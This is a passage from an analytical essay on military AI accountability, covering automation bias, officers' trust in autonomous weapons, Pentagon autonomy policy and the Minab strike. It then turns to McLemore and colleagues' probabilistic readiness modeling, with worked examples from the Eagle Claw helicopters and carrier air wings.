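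Hawley's experience strengthens the reply. He writes that specialists in human error are bad at predicting when accidents will happen but very good at predicting what kind. In 1992 he drafted a paper on the dangers of automated air defense, and after the 2003 shootdowns one of the Army's investigators told him that it had "predicted everything that happened". For the Patriot, at least, there was not much of a gap, because somebody had foreseen the problem and the Army could have controlled it.

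The people at the consoles could not, though, which makes a second objection more damaging, that operators may take the blame for faults in the design. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), accidents are more likely when developers hear from operators only in final testing, when it is too late to change the basic design. Americans for Responsible Innovation treat brittleness and opacity as "upstream design problems, not operator problems", and want certification before the military awards a contract. Earlier certification would improve Clark and McLemore's scheme, because operators could ask for a different design. Once a weapon is finished, they have little choice but to accept its faults.

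Clark and McLemore also use "operators" both for the people who certify a weapon, who may have months to study it, and for those on watch, whose job an Army general described to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Clark and McLemore propose rigorous training, but Hawley is no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be, because people are very poor at watching a machine for the rare moment when it goes wrong. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* similarly finds that interface design can lead even highly trained pilots to rely too much on automation.

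Clark and McLemore are also too confident that investigators can determine the factors behind a mishap. The Defense Science Board often lacked the data to establish exactly what had failed in 2003, and the Patriot's software was much simpler than a modern neural network.

Some of the disagreement is about what "accountable" means. The Navy may relieve a captain whose ship runs aground, even if the captain was asleep and someone else was steering. The captain answers for the ship without necessarily deserving much moral blame, and the practice gives every captain a reason to train the crew well. If Clark and McLemore mean this kind of accountability, the responsibility gap is not much of a problem for their argument, since the Navy can assign command responsibility whether or not anyone foresaw the accident. But command responsibility would not justify punishing an officer as though the accident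 were a personal wrong, and it does not cover the people who designed the weapon.

### What officers trust

Clark and McLemore thought clear accountability would help the public trust military AI, but they had no data on this. Later research has looked at officers instead of the public. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College ran an experiment with officers at his own college and the Naval War College. He describes it in *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), where he defines trust as a decision to use a technology in the belief that it will perform as expected. This definition leaves out any question of the machine's motives, as do Balis and O'Neill in *Trust in AI* (2022).

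Each officer read nine scenarios about the Army using a new AI technology in a large war against a peer enemy. Nine features varied at random across the scenarios: the platform, its purpose, its precision, its autonomy, civilian deaths, soldiers saved, its contribution to the mission, who regulated it, and which other country had it. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled to 0–1. The random variation let him estimate how much each feature changed the average rating.

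| Feature of the AI | Average trust (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| People share control | 0.68 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Moderate precision, the lowest offered | 0.59 |
| Highest level of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with shared control. The highest level of civilian deaths lowered it by 0.31 compared with the lowest, so civilian deaths affected the officers' trust much more than the level of human control did. Average trust in fully autonomous AI was still above the middle of the scale. International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with none. One officer wanted more than 95% accuracy from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable", which suggests that some officers would accept less accountability in exchange for better performance.

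Whether China or Russia had the same technology made no clear difference to the officers' trust. This doesn't fit well with the argument that an opponent's unrestrained AI will push the United States to use its own, although officers might feel they had to use a weapon they didn't trust. The study is limited as evidence about combat because the officers were rating descriptions, without the fatigue and fear of a real crisis. A high rating also doesn't mean that the trust is deserved, since the Patriot crews would presumably have rated their system highly in early March 2003, before it shot down friendly aircraft.

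### Pentagon policy and the Minab school strike

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Lushenko described as existing policy in January 2026. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Supervised defenses that protect a crewed ship from a sudden or very large attack are exempt from the review, so the carrier commander in Clark and McLemore's example would probably be within the rules.

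Hawley's experience gives some reason to doubt that such wording achieves much. Air defense systems had operated for about 20 years under a similar requirement for "positive human control". Nobody had clearly defined the requirement, and in his view officials considered it met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station".

The wording became a public issue in 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the AI company Anthropic clashed over fully automated weapons that could make fatal decisions without human input. Soon afterward, friendly fire brought down a jet in Kuwait, though this time nobody died. *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, in New Lines Magazine, recounts the incident.

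The worst case that year involved AI that helps people choose targets. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the Maven system, built by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. A person made the final decision, and people have since disputed how much the software was to blame.

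When a human makes the decision, there is somebody to hold accountable, as Clark and McLemore demand, but that person may still not have had a fair chance to notice the mistake. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. The time spent on each could have been much longer, because many people may have been checking targets at once and planners may have prepared much of the list before the war. But if the file on the school was out of date, someone might have missed the mistake even after studying it for an hour.

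Clark and McLemore's three questions also leave out the data. An appropriate system, used correctly and behaving as expected, will still recommend striking a school if its records list the building as a military site. The omission is a little surprising because McLemore and Lauzen wrote a good deal about the cost of data in 2018. An investigator at Minab would need to ask how old the intelligence was, who was supposed to update it, and whether the person approving the strike could see its date. As of 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

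## Military readiness as a probability

From 2019 McLemore also worked on measuring military readiness, the ability of a force to carry out a specified mission at a specified time. His main collaborators were Shaun Doheney, Sam Savage and Philip Fahringer, all active in the nonprofit ProbabilityManagement.org.

American military units measure their readiness against a standard in areas from maintenance to dental care, and usually report only whether they are ready. In INFORMS's *Measuring Military Readiness* (2019), McLemore, Doheney, Savage and a Marine officer, Sam Gray, imagine a kingdom with two units of mounted messengers, each with ten riders and needing seven available to count as ready. One morning the king hears that neither unit is ready. The report doesn't show how many riders are available, so it would be the same if all of them had died of the plague.

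A simple "ready" rating also doesn't account for the mission. In *Moving Toward A Holistic, Rigorous, Analytical Readiness Framework*, McLemore, Doheney and colleagues compare two types of aircraft that both work 75% of the time. One breaks down at random, while the other flies for exactly 7.5 hours and then needs 2.5 hours of maintenance. With good scheduling, a commander could have every aircraft of the second type available for a six-hour mission, but none could finish an eight-hour one.

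### Adding up two squadrons

Readiness percentages are also hard to combine. In *Ready For What?*, published in June 2019, Doheney and McLemore asked what happens if a commander sends two squadrons, one with a 60% chance of accomplishing a mission and the other with a 70% chance. The chance of success cannot be 130%, but adding the percentages does give the average number of squadrons that would succeed, 1.3.

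If the squadrons succeed or fail independently, both fail 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%, of the time, so at least one succeeds 88% of the time. Both succeed 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, of the time. But two squadrons on the same carrier are unlikely to be independent. A bad batch of lubricant could ground both, or they might compete for a few spare parts, so that one squadron gets its aircraft flying by taking parts the other needs.

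The table shows ten imagined trials of the mission, where 1 means the squadron succeeds and 0 means it fails. Squadron B succeeds in seven trials in both versions.

| Trial | A | B, sharing A's problems | Total | B, competing with A for parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
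| 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When the squadrons share their problems, both succeed in 60% of trials and at least one succeeds in 70%. When they compete for parts, both succeed in only 30%, but at least one always does. The chance that both succeed can't be higher than 60%, because A succeeds only that often. It can't be lower than 30%, because A fails in only four of the ten trials, so at least three of B's seven successes must come when A also succeeds. A commander who needs both squadrons but knows only that A succeeds 60% of the time and B 70% can't tell where in that range the chance lies.

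The group solves this by storing the columns instead of the percentages. Savage calls each column a stochastic information packet, or SIP. A scenario library holds many SIPs with their trials in the same order, so an event that grounds several aircraft on trial 7 appears in row 7 of all their columns. Shuffling B's column would leave its 70% unchanged but remove its link with A. To combine units, an analyst adds the columns row by row and counts the rows that meet the requirement.

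In the imaginary kingdom, a visitor with a laptop does this for the king. One unit has had seven riders available 21% of the time and the other 38%, and the king adds these to get 59%. The visitor instead adds the two units' riders row by row and finds that together they have at least seven 92% of the time. The figure is high mainly because the units average 11 riders between them and the king still needs only seven.

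### The helicopters of Operation Eagle Claw

The group's real example is Operation Eagle Claw, the attempt in April 1980 to rescue 52 American hostages in Tehran. Eight helicopters left the carrier USS *Nimitz* for a refueling site in the Iranian desert, and the plan required at least six to continue from there. Three had equipment failures, so President Carter called off the mission. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter hit a refueling aircraft and eight Americans died.

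McLemore and colleagues illustrate the problem with eight helicopters that each work 75% of the time, when six are needed. On average six will work, but the chance of having exactly six is 31%, of seven 27% and of eight 10%. These add up to 68%, so the force has a 32% chance of arriving with too few.

Carter said in 2015 that one more helicopter would have rescued the hostages and won him re-election. On the same assumptions, a ninth helicopter would have raised the chance of having at least six working helicopters from 68% to 83%. Because three of the original eight failed, the ninth would have had a 75% chance of bringing the number back up to six. The team would then still have had to carry out the rescue.

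The calculation treats the failures as independent, although the helicopters flew through the same dust clouds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one mission in four meets dust, and that each helicopter works 45% of the time in dust and 85% without it. The average is still 75%, but spare helicopters are less useful.

| Helicopters sent | Chance of at least six, independent failures | Chance of at least six, with shared dust |
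|---|---|---|
| 8 | 68% | 69% |
| 9 | 83% | 77% |
| 10 | 92% | 81% |
| 15 | 99.9% | 93% |

A planner who ignored the dust would think ten helicopters gave a better than 90% chance of success. McLemore and colleagues ask why anyone should pay for a 99.9% chance when 90% is adequate. If failures are independent, the higher chance requires five more helicopters in this example. They argue that the commanders who run operations in each region have little reason to make this tradeoff, because they request the forces and the services pay for them.

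McLemore and Alderson discussed a similar link in their 2018 article on fuel for a Pacific war, though without calculating probabilities. Several local suppliers are little help if a war with China closes all their markets at once. Chinese investors owned half of a Singapore refinery that was a key supplier to the US military, and might choose not to honor its contracts. Prices can also rise everywhere together. Between 2005 and 2011, sudden price changes left the Pentagon with a net $27 billion in unbudgeted fuel costs.

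They model their proposed reserve of fuel aboard commercial tankers on the federal agency that buys drugs for public health emergencies, some of whose contracts let it buy large amounts only if an emergency comes. The reserve would spread the risk over many ships, but that would offer little protection if all the owners refused to sail. A scenario library with a column for each supplier, fuel terminal and tanker would be a good way to test the idea.

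### The air wing model

*Calculating Carrier Air Wing Readiness* (Doheney, McLemore and Savage, 2019) applies the method to all the aircraft on a carrier. Each aircraft has a column of 10,000 ones and zeros, one for each trial. Adding the columns of ten F/A-18 fighters gives the column for a squadron, and adding four squadron columns gives the column for the carrier's 40 strike fighters. In trial 343, a problem grounds every F/A-18 and also the Growlers, which are a variant of the same jet. A model that simulated the two types independently would usually have the Growlers flying in that trial.

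A commander enters how many aircraft of each type a mission needs, and an Excel spreadsheet immediately gives the chance of having them. In the published example, that chance is 82%. If the wing falls short, there is a 40% chance that the cause is a lack of Growlers (about 720 of the 1,800 failed trials). Commanders can use this figure to judge where extra spare parts might help most.

All these numbers are invented. Doheney and colleagues call their data "strictly notional" but say squadrons already keep the maintenance and supply records the model would need. A later version of the spreadsheet adds pilots, since readiness also depends on having people to fly the aircraft.

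The first article was "Operational Readiness Rollup", which Doheney, McLemore and Savage published in September 2019 in *Phalanx*, the magazine of the Military Operations Research Society (MORS). It won the 2020 John K. Walker, Jr. Award for the magazine's best technical article of the previous year. The articles on the air wing and the messengers followed that December. In 2021 the group published "Military Readiness Modeling" in the society's journal, extending the method to different services and to missions at uncertain future times. The group's Eagle Claw article for the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC) came out that May.

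The spreadsheets are free on the nonprofit's *Military Readiness* page. One compares the cost of taking spare parts on a deployment with the chance of flying a given number of sorties. McLemore also helped explain another, which estimates the chance that the mission in *Top Gun: Maverick* succeeds.

The evidence from real use comes mostly from outside the military. McLemore and colleagues report that a global energy company has used the approach in oil exploration, and a large utility has used it to choose ways to reduce risk. In 2017 the nonprofit used it to teach portfolio theory to eighth graders in Oakland, who picked it up quickly. So the method is usable, and simple enough for military staff. But the articles on the messengers, the air wing and Eagle Claw don't show whether it would predict readiness well, because they never compare a forecast with what a real unit later managed to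 do.

### Objections

The arithmetic is sound, so the main doubts are about the numbers in the library. Maintenance records can show how often a jet has a flat tire, but they are much less informative about how often a fault grounds the whole fleet, because that is rare. Peacetime records also contain no battle damage. Small samples are another problem. If the kingdom's two years of records are monthly, the 92% that the king relies on when he invades his neighbor means 22 months out of 24, which is consistent with a true figure from about 73% to 99%.

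Units may also report false numbers. A reader of the Eagle Claw article recalled sailing in 1980 on the carrier *Eisenhower*, on its way to relieve the *Nimitz*. Headquarters wanted at least 80% of the air wing's aircraft to have all their systems working, and the real figure was about 65%. After repeated queries, the staff gave in and sent the numbers headquarters wanted. If a mission needs eight out of ten aircraft and their failures are independent, reporting 80% instead of 65% raises the calculated chance of having enough from 26% to 68%.

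In the messenger article, McLemore and his co-authors call for an audit trail for the data and say commanders should not be able to "override" it. They argue that a commander who dislikes the forecast should accept the risk openly. But an audit trail shows only where a number came from, and the *Eisenhower* staff's figures would have come from the proper source.

Jesse Schmitt, writing in CIMSEC's *Redefining Readiness Week*, blames a system in which everyone wants to show the boss a green slide, all the way up to Congress. Reporting probabilities could help a little. A pass mark of 80% gives a squadron at 78% a strong reason to round up, and the extra two points matter less without it. But if a superior demands a 90% chance of success, the squadron will again be tempted to round up.

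Another reader objected that counting helicopters leaves out people, supplies and training, and suggested measuring how well units perform their tasks. One of the authors replied that the framework can combine different kinds of readiness and that they were "agnostic" about what the military measures. This is a fair answer about the arithmetic, but it leaves the military to decide what to measure, which is harder. Schmitt points out that a unit can be proficient at its tasks and still not be effective in a war, and the United States has not fought an industrial equal since 1945. There is therefore little data for estimating the probability of winning such a war.

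McLemore and colleagues say the data standard is free, needs no particular software and can be added to the existing system in stages. According to the messenger article, adoption should grow "at little cost". That is probably true of the spreadsheets, but cleaning up and connecting the data behind them could be expensive. In Military Times' *New data model predicts how deployments affect future readiness* (2022), Kimberly Jackson, then the Pentagon official in charge of force readiness, complained of data "siloed all over" the department. McLemore and Lauzen had warned the Navy in 2018 that data would cost it more than algorithms.

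### What the Pentagon uses instead

There is no public sign that the military has adopted the group's method. In a 2024 conference talk, *Military Readiness Modeling*, McLemore was still recommending it and describing what it could do "if implemented by the military".

In 2021, Gen. Charles Brown of the Air Force and Gen. David Berger of the Marine Corps called for a better understanding of risk, including "to what, for how long, and probability". In response, the Marine Corps developed readiness forecasts, which the deputy secretary of defense chose as a pilot for the whole department. These forecasts led to the Readiness Decision Impact Model, which estimates how a decision such as a new deployment will affect readiness beyond the current budget year.

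Benjamin Hull, who worked on the Marine forecasts and then took charge of the department's model, has since written a book on the subject, *Ready or Not* (Hull, 2026). He wants to sort out what the military can and cannot measure well, and to use the results for decisions about the future as well as reports on the past. He too uses invented unit data because the real data are classified, and he says the secrecy can hold back research on the subject. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether McLemore's method would improve on the existing reports.

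Phillips, Pollmann and colleagues at RAND (2025) found a similar gap between data and decisions. In *Risk Management of Strategic Readiness*, they conclude that the Pentagon has plenty of readiness data but struggles to turn it into timely assessments, partly because it is unsure of the data's quality, and that its methods for analyzing risk are inconsistent. The researchers recommend clear risk thresholds and more modeling and simulation, which McLemore's group would welcome, but do not include scenario libraries among their main recommendations.

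The Air Force has chosen simpler measures, called Readiness Informed Metrics, which compare the number of working aircraft with the number a unit needs for its mission (Cox, 2026, *ACC's New Readiness Metric*). In an officer's hypothetical example, a wing that needs 150 of its 200 aircraft but has only 100 working is 50 short. Whole numbers are easy to understand and can be added up from squadrons to wings and commands.

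This fixes two of the faults McLemore complained of, since the count is tied to a mission and can be added up. But it doesn't give the probability of having enough aircraft next week. If each of the 200 aircraft independently had a 75% chance of working, the wing would average 150 working aircraft and meet its requirement only a little more than half the time. Ryan Stillwell, a former bomber squadron commander, complains that a unit that wanted only to maximize its working aircraft would "barely ever fly" them, and its crews would get no practice. Another former commander told Cox that the monthly readiness reports had never changed anything in the unit. A better forecast could also have no effect.

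The group is still promoting its approach. Fahringer's talk at the June 2026 MORS symposium was titled "Readiness is relative and qualitative, but it shouldn't be". Savage announced in *CEU Course* that *Phalanx* had accepted a new article by him and McLemore, which uses the same kind of data to assign weapons to targets. They propose looking for the plan with the best chance of winning, whereas analysts usually look for the one with the best average result.

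A plan that destroys more targets on average can be less likely to succeed. Suppose an attack succeeds only if it destroys three radars. One plan has an independent 60% chance of destroying each radar, so it destroys 1.8 on average but gets all three only 22% of the time. Another plan destroys all three half the time and none otherwise. It destroys fewer on average, 1.5, but is more than twice as likely to succeed.
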